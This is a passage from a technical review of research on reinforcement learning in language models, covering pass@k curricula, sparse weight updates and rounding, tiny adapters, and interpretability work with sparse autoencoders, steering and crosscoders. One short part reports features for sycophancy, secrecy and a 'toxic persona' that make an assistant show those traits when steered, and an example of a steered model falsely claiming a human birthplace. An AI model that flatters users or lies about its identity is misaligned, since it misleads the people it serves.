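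On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement improved single attempts, but the models solved no more problems within 128 attempts than before, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. But when Zhang and colleagues rewarded the models on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the models also solved more of the 15-to-20-operation problems within 128 attempts, with gains of up to 42 percentage points. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model fails on the first attempt but solves within many, and updating the selection as the model improves. By this account, whether reinforcement appears to draw out existing behaviour or build new computation depends partly on the problems researchers choose.

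Ordinary text prediction can also help a model solve hard problems. Zhang and colleagues split a fixed amount of computing between predicting worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations and reinforcement. On the hardest problems, this did 10.8% better than using the same amount of computing for reinforcement alone. Those problems still benefited from giving reinforcement the larger share, while problems with 11 to 14 operations needed only a little reinforcement.

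### Reinforcement before pretraining is finished

Reinforcement can improve a model early in pretraining, even when the model rarely succeeds. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1B-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement to versions saved along the way. The version saved after 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of the school word problems in GSM8K at the first attempt. Reinforcement raised this to about 18% and also increased the number of problems solved within 32 attempts.

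The effect of reinforcement depended on the model's earlier training. Bansal and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same questions, which greatly increased the number of problems it solved within 32 attempts. Reinforcement then slightly reduced that number. They conclude that the narrowing other researchers have blamed on reinforcement comes from the fine-tuning before it. After fine-tuning, the model has already seen how to solve the training questions, so it has less to discover through reinforcement.

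This can't fully explain Yue's results, because the mathematics models in that study were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Qwen's late pretraining data may have included many worked solutions, which could have had a similar effect, but nobody outside the company can check.

The sampling budget is also much smaller than Yue's. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt will solve about 48% of them within 32 attempts and nearly all of them within 256. So an improvement at 32 attempts may consist of solutions that the earlier model would have found with more attempts. Some training runs on the earliest versions (4 to 10 billion tokens) failed to improve at all, and Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked.

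On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement did worse than fine-tuning on worked solutions. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-rich text to pretraining substantially increased the gains from reinforcement. Making the model four times larger improved its scores before reinforcement but hardly changed how much reinforcement added. In general, versions of the model that solved more problems within a given number of attempts before reinforcement also solved more afterwards.

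### A little outside help

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) deal with problems that yield no rewards by having a teacher write some of the solutions. In each round, they sample the current model up to 256 times on every training problem. They pick ten problems that it solves only after many attempts and ten that are slightly too hard for it, and fine-tune it on solutions from the teacher. They then apply GRPO to a wider set of problems, chosen so that the model solves enough of them at least some of the time. Three rounds use only a few dozen teacher-written solutions.

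They tested this on five models with three mathematics benchmarks. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The starting models left 538 problems unsolved in total, and after the curriculum the models solved 226 of these. They must also have failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved, because the total number unsolved fell only to 350.

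These gains come partly from the teacher's solutions, which may have contributed new methods or may only have shown the models how to set out an answer. Qwen2.5-7B's starting score on MATH500 was 17.7% with one attempt, about half of what Yue and colleagues measured for the same model, which suggests that formatting or length limits lowered the score. Ordinary RLVR also raised Qwen3-8B from 12% to 37% on the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, slightly more than the curriculum did. The study is good evidence that a small amount of supervision can get reinforcement started on problems where it would otherwise stall, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement adds after that.

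### When a skill is missing altogether

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much a model had read about the setting of a word problem, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In one experiment, pretraining included long problems in one setting but only the simplest, two-operation problems in another. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or less, reinforcement did not teach the model to solve longer problems there. With 1%, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in that setting, even though pretraining had included only two-operation problems there.

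Marks and colleagues cite two fine-tuning studies, by Guo and colleagues on ciphers and by Donoway and colleagues on chess, that give opposing evidence on whether later training can supply skills a model lacks. The chess result suggests that post-training need not be limited to skills from pretraining. But neither result settles whether reinforcement alone could build a missing basic skill, because a model that always fails can learn from examples to imitate but not from a reward for success. Yuan and colleagues leave that possibility open, though they think random exploration would be a very inefficient way to build such a skill.

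### Is a new combination a new ability?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still argue that reinforcement built nothing new. The models already knew every operation, and reinforcement helped only where they could sometimes combine operations or had been shown how. Reinforcement may even have restored an ability that Yuan's and Qu's models had lost. Both had just been fine-tuned on single-operation problems, which could have taught them to perform one operation and stop. That would explain why Yuan's starting model so often ignored the rest of the problem, and why 100 examples made such a difference to Qwen3-1.7B, since 100 examples seem too few to teach a network to perform operations in sequence.

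But if combining known steps never counts as a new ability, hardly anything does. A mathematician's new proof also uses familiar kinds of inference, and the new part is knowing which to use and in what order. If a new ability means solving problems that the base model could not solve within a stated number of samples, several of these models acquired one. The sceptic's explanation also fits Abdulsalam's letter-rewriting network poorly. That network had no fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement, and its pretraining text contained no compressed steps, so reinforcement could not have restored an earlier habit of writing them.

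A model that succeeds on unseen combinations has not just memorised the answers it was rewarded for. Yuan's model handled longer chains, a different puzzle and functions it had not seen during reinforcement. Reinforcement could still have either built a general skill or switched on an existing one, because both should work on unfamiliar problems.

How the skill spreads is more informative. If reinforcement switches on a general ability to combine steps, the ability should appear fairly quickly and work in most arrangements. A skill built from practice is more likely to grow slowly and have gaps near the edge of what the model has practised. Yuan's transfer from strings to Countdown fits the first pattern rather well. Three other results look more like the second: the logic model never found absorption, the Countdown models struggled with right-leaning trees, and the letter-rewriting network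 accumulated shortcuts over thousands of rounds.

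## Do sparse weight changes show that nothing new was built?

Test results leave it unclear whether reinforcement learning draws out an existing skill or builds a new one, so some researchers have compared models' weights before and after training. Many of the stored weights don't change at all, but this doesn't prove that the model is only using what it already had. The share of unchanged weights depends heavily on how computers round numbers, and models can perform equally well after very different changes to their weights.

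### How many weights change?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers ten models and seven algorithms, including GRPO and several kinds of preference tuning. Reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. The share left unchanged, called the update sparsity, was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had an update sparsity of only 6% to 15%.

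The changes were spread across the layers. A network keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and nearly all of the matrices had a similar share of changed entries. The changes also had nearly full rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to it, where each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. A sparse change can still have a high rank. For example, changing every entry on the diagonal of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix alters only one entry in every 4,096, yet the change has full rank, the highest possible.

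Separate runs tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two runs from the start, but froze every weight that the original run had left unchanged. The new models ended up with nearly the same weights as the originals and did at least as well on every test.

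Sparse weight changes look like elicitation because most of the network stays the same and different runs tend to change the same part of it, as if pretraining had prepared that part in advance. A later paper, *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that sparse updates may help explain why the results of reinforcement learning depend so strongly on what the base model can do.

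The 2025 experiments also show that sparsity is not specific to rewards. After SFT on a model's own correct answers, 91% of its weights were unchanged. Preference tuning on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Sparsity seems to depend mostly on whether the training text resembles what the model would have written itself.

### Rounding hides small changes

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values grows with the size of the number, so a fixed tolerance can hide changes in small weights but not in large ones. Near 0.001 the gap is about 0.0000076, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged.

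*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure, which counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. That is still more than the 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT, but it can be much lower than the share measured with the fixed tolerance. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5B mathematics model, the stricter measure gave 54%, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed tolerance and got 77%.

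Even the stricter measure misses changes that are too small for bfloat16 to record. For example, the next bfloat16 value above 0.02002 is 0.02014. A typical reinforcement learning step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight at 0.02002 would move to 0.020023, which rounds back to 0.02002. It would take about 21 steps in the same direction to pass the halfway point and round up to 0.02014.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients, but about 99% showed no change in bfloat16. Mukherjee and colleagues had described most of the weights in one run as untouched throughout training, but nearly all of those weights probably had nonzero gradients too.

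Miahi and Belilovsky trace the effect to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the same amount, set by the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a single step is too small to show up in about 95% of the weights. Raising the rate makes more changes visible, but in their experiments training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

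Whether the hidden changes are kept or lost depends on the training program. Many programs keep a second copy of the weights in float32, a more precise format in which small steps add up. Programs that store only bfloat16 values lose the small steps, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that they need a higher learning rate to compensate.

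Suppose a program with a float32 copy takes 400 steps of 3 × 10⁻⁶. If every step moves our example weight upwards, it rises by 0.0012, or about ten gaps. If the steps go up and down at random, it typically ends only about √400 × 0.000003 = 0.00006 from where it started, which is close to the halfway point. So a weight can change at every step and still look untouched at the end of the run. In line with this, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes updates that are nearly dense in float32 while about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stay the same.

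Two experiments support the rounding explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in float32 and got models that performed identically, but the updates were not sparse at all. The updates also had full rank, with both reinforcement learning and SFT. If a sparse change and a dense one lead to the same performance, we can't tell from sparsity alone whether the model learned something new.

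### Where the changes go

Rounding also applies to SFT, so it doesn't fully explain why SFT changes so many more weights. Part of the difference comes from the higher learning rates that developers usually use for SFT. Zhu and colleagues think other factors also contribute, and they describe three "gates" that a reinforcement update passes through.

The first gate limits the size of the update. The model trains on its own samples, so each step shifts its output probabilities only slightly, even without a KL penalty. The second gate affects the update's direction. After pretraining, the model's outputs are much more sensitive to some weight changes than to others, so a step that can shift the outputs only slightly tends to favour the changes they are less sensitive to. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest of the remaining changes.

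To test the idea about direction, Zhu and colleagues split each weight matrix into patterns, each a column times a row, and ranked them by strength. The strongest patterns, or principal directions, amplify their inputs most. Reinforcement learning barely altered them, while SFT shifted them considerably more. Reinforcement learning also changed the individual weights that contribute most to these patterns less often than expected by chance, and it changed small weights more often. Rounding probably explains some of the result for individual weights, since a smaller update is enough to change a small weight.

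They also trained only the half of the weights that matter most to the strongest patterns, and the model learned poorly. When they instead trained the other half, plus any weights that were small to begin with, the model did about as well as with full training.

This is better evidence for elicitation than the number of changed weights, because it suggests that reinforcement leaves the network's main machinery in place. But a pattern's strength measures how much it amplifies its input, not how useful it is. A weak pattern could still carry a skill that the model rarely needs, and reinforcement could build a new procedure by changing how strong patterns feed into one another.

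### Same places, opposite pushes

Zhu and colleagues also compared five runs that started from the same 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined closely, both runs in a pair changed about 58% of the weights that either one changed, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. The changed weights formed visible stripes across the matrices.

Different runs change overlapping parts of the network, but they change them in different ways. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu and colleagues compared pairs of reinforcement-trained models and found that their weight updates were nearly orthogonal in every layer, meaning that the direction of one update was almost no help in predicting the direction of the other.

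These findings are compatible. Suppose one run changes four weights by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and another changes the same four by +1, −1, +1 and −1. The locations overlap completely, but multiplying the two changes to each weight and adding the results gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the updates are orthogonal.

Wu and colleagues suggest that independent runs find different shortcuts to the same skill. Most of the weight change could also be noise from random sampling. If a shared, useful change made up a tenth of each update's length and the rest were unrelated, the similarity between the updates would be only 0.01, where 1 means identical directions. Averaging two such models should keep the shared change and cancel some of the noise, so the averaged model should do well. But when Wu and colleagues combined two 7B models trained by reinforcement learning, the combined model scored below the average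 of the two on school word problems. Combining two models trained by supervised fine-tuning raised the score. This favours the view that the runs learned different things, although it rests on one pair of models.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require training any particular set of weights, either. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) picked 1% of a small model's weights at random and trained only those. Nearly all of the 20 random selections they tried matched or beat full training, though any two shared almost no weights. Performance collapsed only when they trained fewer than about one weight in 10,000. The part of the network that Mukherjee and colleagues identified is therefore one of many that would have worked, which weakens the idea that pretraining prepared a special part for reinforcement learning to adjust.

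To find out why unrestricted runs overlap in the weights they change, Zhu and colleagues rewrote a few layers before training without changing what the network does. Where one matrix passes numbers directly to another, they applied a rotation in the first and undid it in the second, much as doubling one multiplier and halving the next leaves the product unchanged. They then trained the network with reinforcement learning. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in the rewritten layers but stayed high in the others. The location of the changes therefore depends on how the network stores a computation, even when the computation itself is the same.

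### Training with thirteen numbers

Researchers can also restrict the size of the change before training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each matrix. At rank 1, the correction is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reported that reinforcement learning with rank-1 corrections performed as well on mathematics as training all the weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, this meant training about 3 million numbers instead of 8 billion.

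Researchers at Thinking Machines, an AI company, had expected this because rewards carry little information. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so the scores supplied at most about 320,000 bits in total, far less than 3 million numbers can hold. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

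In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. They generated fixed random patterns for each weight matrix and trained only the strengths of those patterns, using the same 13 strengths throughout the network. SFT with the same setup reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed, and that training may have changed only its style, for example by making its answers longer.

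That explanation is plausible for GSM8K, where the model may have had little to learn. In another of their comparisons, which takes its baseline from a different study, the same model scores 88% before any training. Much of the gain from 76% may therefore have come from answer format or test settings. Their harder tests are more informative. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

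| Model | Before training | 196 numbers | 100,352 numbers | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 53.2% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 43.7% | 55.0% | 59.5% |

With 196 trainable numbers, the Instruct model got 87% of the improvement from full training, but the Math model got only 29%. The Math model had more to gain and needed a much larger update. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models to reach similar scores. All of these tests were in mathematics. The 13-number result seems to come from an unusually easy case.

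The method also complicates Zhu and colleagues' account. Morris and colleagues built their corrections entirely from each matrix's strongest patterns, which full training mostly avoids. Zhu and colleagues had found that another adapter aimed at these patterns brought no clear benefit and often made training collapse at high learning rates. Avoiding these patterns may make full training more stable, but a model can evidently improve without doing so.

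Equal scores don't guarantee that a small correction and full training produce the same solution. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. A rank-1 correction that matches full training on a mathematics test might behave differently on other tasks.

### What a small change can do

The experiments with small adapters limit how much reinforcement learning could have added. The rules of algebra and a knowledge of English can't fit into 26 bytes, so the Instruct model must have already had nearly everything it needed to solve those problems. The limit is looser for larger updates, since even 5% of an 8-billion-parameter model is 400 million weights.

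But a little information can be enough to make a model do something it would almost never have done before. Picking the best of 1,024 samples takes 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, enough to distinguish about 4 × 10⁶² settings of the 13 numbers. Most of those settings are probably useless, and many must be nearly equivalent. Still, the small size of the update doesn't show that the starting model could have produced the same result in a practical number of samples.

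A small change can also redirect a large computation. Changing one "less than" sign to "greater than" will make a sorting program put its whole list in reverse order. Qu's models had learned two operations on digit strings but did not combine them. In principle, changing a few weights to pass the result of one operation to the other might be enough to fix this, and that would count as construction. But if the model could already combine the operations and rarely did so, an equally small change might just make it do so more often. Counting the changed weights would not distinguish these cases.

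Conversely, a change to every weight may have no effect, as with the rotated layers. The 13-number method adjusts nearly every weight it is applied to, at least before rounding, because each of its patterns covers a whole matrix. Yet the adjustment contains only 26 bytes of information. The amount of information in a change limits what the model could have learned, but the number of weights that change does not.

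Changing the optimizer can greatly change how many weights training alters, with little effect on performance. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and with plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW changed about 9% of the weights and plain gradient descent about 0.01%, yet the two models averaged 55.6% and 55.8% on the same set of mathematics and science tests. These results give no reason to think that only one of the models learned a new skill.

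Weight changes are also a worse guide to forgetting than changes in a model's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier on a new task and measured how much it forgot of an old one. Various measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. The shift in the network's output probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence, explained 96%. In their language models, a similar KL measure explained 71%.

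Researchers can predict which weights will be useful before training starts. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how sensitive a base model's output probabilities were to each weight. They then trained only the 0.1% of weights to which the outputs were most sensitive, and got 85% of the improvement from full training. The measurement uses no rewards or correct answers, so it identifies weights that have a large effect on what the model writes, whatever the model goes on to learn. The result therefore does not show that the model's new ability was already in those weights.

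Zhang and colleagues also note that sparse changes appear in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides it token by token. The teacher can pass on things the student didn't know. If this training also leaves most stored weights unchanged, the source of the training text explains the sparsity better than the absence of anything new does.

A large change doesn't prove that reinforcement learning built something new, either. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the two ProRL models had the lowest sparsity of any trained by reinforcement learning, with only 36% and 38% of their weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues credit these models with new abilities, but the models were also trained for more than 3,000 steps. Wu and colleagues found that sparsity falls as training goes on, even when accuracy is not steadily improving. Over a longer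 run, more weights have time to drift past a rounding boundary.

A fairer test would compare two runs of the same length, with the same starting model, optimizer and learning rate. One would use problems that the model already solves in a few samples, and the other would use problems that require a combination it has never produced in a large number of samples. If both runs succeeded and changed the weights to a similar extent, sparse changes would be weak evidence that nothing new was built.

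## What does reinforcement change in the network's internal workings?

Some researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it produces while processing a text, because counting changed weights doesn't show what the network computes. Their results suggest that models trained with reinforcement learning mostly reuse the base model's concepts and reasoning steps. Reinforcement may add rules for when to use them, but current tools are poorly suited to finding such rules.

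### Features, steering and ablation

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. After each layer, the token has a list of activations, which is 2,048 numbers long in a small model such as Qwen2.5-3B. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, but a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers, often does. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list h from a few entries in a large dictionary:

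h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each f measures how active its feature is. Nearly all the f's are zero for any one token, so researchers can often guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

Researchers can test such a guess by steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes, and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. In ablation, they remove a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and see what the model can no longer do.

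### What carries over from the base model

If post-training gave a network a new set of concepts, an autoencoder trained on the base model should work badly on the post-trained one. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested this on Gemma 2 2B by replacing activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. This raised the loss in predicting text by 0.863 for the base model and 0.886 for the chat version. Marks and colleagues cite several other studies in which autoencoders transferred well.

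But an average over web text could hide new features. Suppose the chat model used a new feature on 1% of tokens, and the loss on each of those tokens rose by 2 without it. The average loss would rise by only 0.02, about the difference between the two models. Web text also rarely requires the behaviour that post-training teaches.

Character traits also seem to carry over from pretraining to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active when people in pretraining text show those traits. Steering with these features makes the Assistant show the same traits, and a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o has a similar effect.

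The Assistant appears to originate partly in the base model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the activations of the model answering as itself, and called the resulting direction the Assistant axis. Steering a model away from the Assistant end makes it more likely to adopt another identity. For example, when Qwen 3 32B was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it. With steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

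Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis exists before post-training. They extracted it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

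Because this experiment tests a direction from the chat model in the base model, it is better at finding what the two share than what the chat model gained. Like the autoencoder test, it also covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement.

### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared reasoning models trained in different ways, using nine pairs of base and reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models came from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, which used reinforcement learning. Another four learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and QwQ-32B went through SFT and then reinforcement learning.

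The researchers first trained an autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features on each reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. With so few features, it sorted the sentences into broad kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they then trained a vector that steers the base model towards it.

In the main test, the base model generates the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. Only when their choices of next token differ does the program steer the base model. It uses the reasoning model's activations to determine which kind of step should come next, then applies the vector for that kind of step. A small extra network sets the steering strength. The base model still generates every token, unlike in the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, where the trained model supplied about 4% of them.

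Three of the reasoning models share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easy to compare. Their scores on MATH500 were:

| Reasoning model | Base model alone | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (reinforcement) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B (SFT) | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B (SFT, then reinforcement) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

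Across MATH500, GSM8K and another 1,000 competition problems, steering closed 76% of the gap on average for the four models trained only by reinforcement, and 11% for the other five. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while imitating a stronger model teaches it new ones.

In control tests on two of the reinforcement pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of their gap, compared with only 20% to 28% when the program chose the kind of step at random. Steering in random directions made the base models perform worse than no steering. In the main test, the program steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens for the reinforcement-trained models, so the gains came from relatively few interventions of the right kind.

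Results from small models and easy problems raise the 76% average substantially. For the smallest pair, steering recovered 107% of the gap on one benchmark, but that gap was only about 10 percentage points. For the 7B and 32B models on the two competition sets, steering recovered about half the gap. The rest could reflect new ways of reasoning, or steering with a handful of vectors may be too crude to recover it.

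The vectors for the reinforcement-trained models seem more likely to have worked because the base model could already take the steps than because the vectors taught it something. Teaching was possible, since the researchers trained the vectors to make the base model match the reasoning model's next token. But they trained the vectors for the distilled models in the same way, and those did little.

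However, the reasoning model decided when to take these steps throughout the test, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the base model had a rule for making those decisions. If reinforcement built that rule, it built new computation, even if every step the rule calls on was already in the base model.

### Attention heads that emerge in training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for new structure in attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They gave the starting model and the trained model each problem with two different openings to the answer, one in the model's own style, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and one in the other model's style. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the resulting difference in the model's output, and kept the strongest connections as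 the model's "circuit". A head counts as emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct produced many emergent heads. About half appeared in the first 100 training steps, and most lasted until the end. GRPO produced far fewer, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues see this as a search in which training tries out heads and drops those that don't help.

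The difference may partly reflect the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for SFT. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO recruited many heads in Llama-3.2-1B at an even lower rate. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama, which was weaker at mathematics, had broader skills to learn. If so, how much reinforcement changes a network depends on what it could already do.

Removing the emergent heads had mixed effects. Park and colleagues set 5 to 10 of them to zero in a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 26.6% to 16.6%, a loss of three problems. Removing emergent heads from the 7B version raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 53.3%. When they removed about ten heads that had emerged in their own SFT run, scores on every benchmark fell sharply, often to nearly zero. These heads may not have been specialised for reasoning,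 however, because removing heads linked to trivia questions also reduced the distilled 1.5B model's scores to zero.

The GRPO experiment instead changed the strength of the emergent heads in the starting model. Halving the output of heads that had emerged after 100 training steps on GSM8K cut that model's score on the 2024 AIME from 13.3% to 3.3%, but raised its MATH500 score from 56% to 63%. These heads were therefore already affecting the model's answers before GRPO, so "emergent" here seems to mean newly important rather than newly built.

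The method could also make heads look new when they aren't. Each model's circuit comes from text in that model's own style, so a head may enter the circuit because the text is different. The starting models were also already instruction-tuned, so a head missing from their circuits might still have been important in the original base model.

### Features with no counterpart in the base model

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the trained model, and comparing their lengths shows which model uses the feature more:

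share = ‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means only the trained model uses it.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. Most features had shares close to 0.5 in every comparison. SFT produced many features with shares above 0.8, including some near 1, while reinforcement learning produced very few.

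Shi and colleagues then asked why reinforcement on mathematics had also improved the models' answers to general multiple-choice questions. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, and looked for features that were consistently more active in the trained model. They found 50 in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. Switching these features on in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and test. They infer that the base models already had the knowledge but didn't activate it.

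Much of this effect could come from simply disturbing the model's answers, which weakens the evidence. A model that has answered a four-option question wrongly has a one-in-three chance of being right if it switches to another option at random, and eight of the ten reported gains were below 40%. Switching on the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone.

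In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement to call tools, such as a function that splits a list. They appear to have found a feature that only the trained version has. The feature responds to the formatting around tool calls, and steering the trained version with it raised by 65 percentage points the share of prompts on which the model named a valid tool.

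But Shportko and colleagues reserved a tenth of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model, so it would have labelled those features as exclusive even if the two models had been identical. The steering also seems to have made the model more likely to call tools, whether or not it had a reason to. In one example, the unsteered model asked what the user wanted, while the steered model made up a request to split a list and then called the right tool. Shportko and colleagues don't claim that the base model couldn't use tools, and they didn't search for prompts that might have drawn out that ability.

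Marks and colleagues cite other crosscoder studies that did find features specific to post-trained models, although these made up less than 1% of features in one study. Many of these features relate to refusing requests, responding to false information or answering questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues say there is currently no good way to tell whether such features extend the Assistant's character or were learned from scratch.

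### How routing can look like amplification

Venhoff's distinction between how and when also appears in *Select and Improve*, which used a task where the researchers controlled the available strategies. They invented symbols for the numbers 0 to 10 and set two kinds of problem. In the first, the model is given a starting number and a series of operations and must find the result. In the second, it is given the operations and the result and must find the starting number. The model can work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind, or backwards by undoing them, which suits the second.

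The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions that worked forwards, backwards or a random mixture of both, and then applied reinforcement learning to longer problems. Accuracy on new problems of the longer kind was:

| Strategies taught by SFT | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

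The model that could use both strategies had been selecting between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to match the strategy to the problem. Its accuracy in carrying out each strategy also improved, but more slowly. The models that could use only one strategy never learned the other.

This routing can look like a general amplification of one kind of reasoning if only the overall share of each kind of solution is measured. When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the share of forward solutions rose from about half to about 90%, even though the model had moved away from forward reasoning on the other problems. When the two kinds of problem were equally common, the share stayed near half while accuracy doubled. *Select and Improve* suggests that routing may similarly explain why reinforcement made DeepSeek-R1 backtrack more often.

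For any single problem, routing counts as elicitation, because the starting model already chose the right strategy about half the time. That reasoning doesn't extend to the rule for matching strategies to problems, because a model choosing at random would pick the right strategy for 20 problems in a row only about once in a million attempts. Sampling one problem at a time would show that both strategies were available, but not that the model lacked a rule for choosing between them. *Select and Improve* classified written solutions and did not examine activations, so where the network stores this rule is unknown.

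The same could happen with characters. In the example of Alice and Bob, both characters come from pretraining, but the rule for switching between them is new. Marks and colleagues expect such a rule to be simple and to serve a goal that developers could predict from the training.

### Do the tools favour old features?

Marks and colleagues raise an objection to their own evidence. Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns later. Researchers would then find mostly reused features, even if the model had also learned many new ones.

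Studies of features could miss new computation that reinforcement builds. An autoencoder trained on the base model can describe the model after reinforcement only in terms of the base model's features, and anything else ends up in the reconstruction error. Researchers also name features by reading the texts that activate them, which works best for concepts that people write about. A feature that reinforcement built because it raised scores might not match any such concept. Venhoff and colleagues add that a rule for coordinating several kinds of reasoning step is difficult to break down into separate features. Studies of features have found mostly reuse, but they would also find this if reinforcement mainly built rules of that kind.

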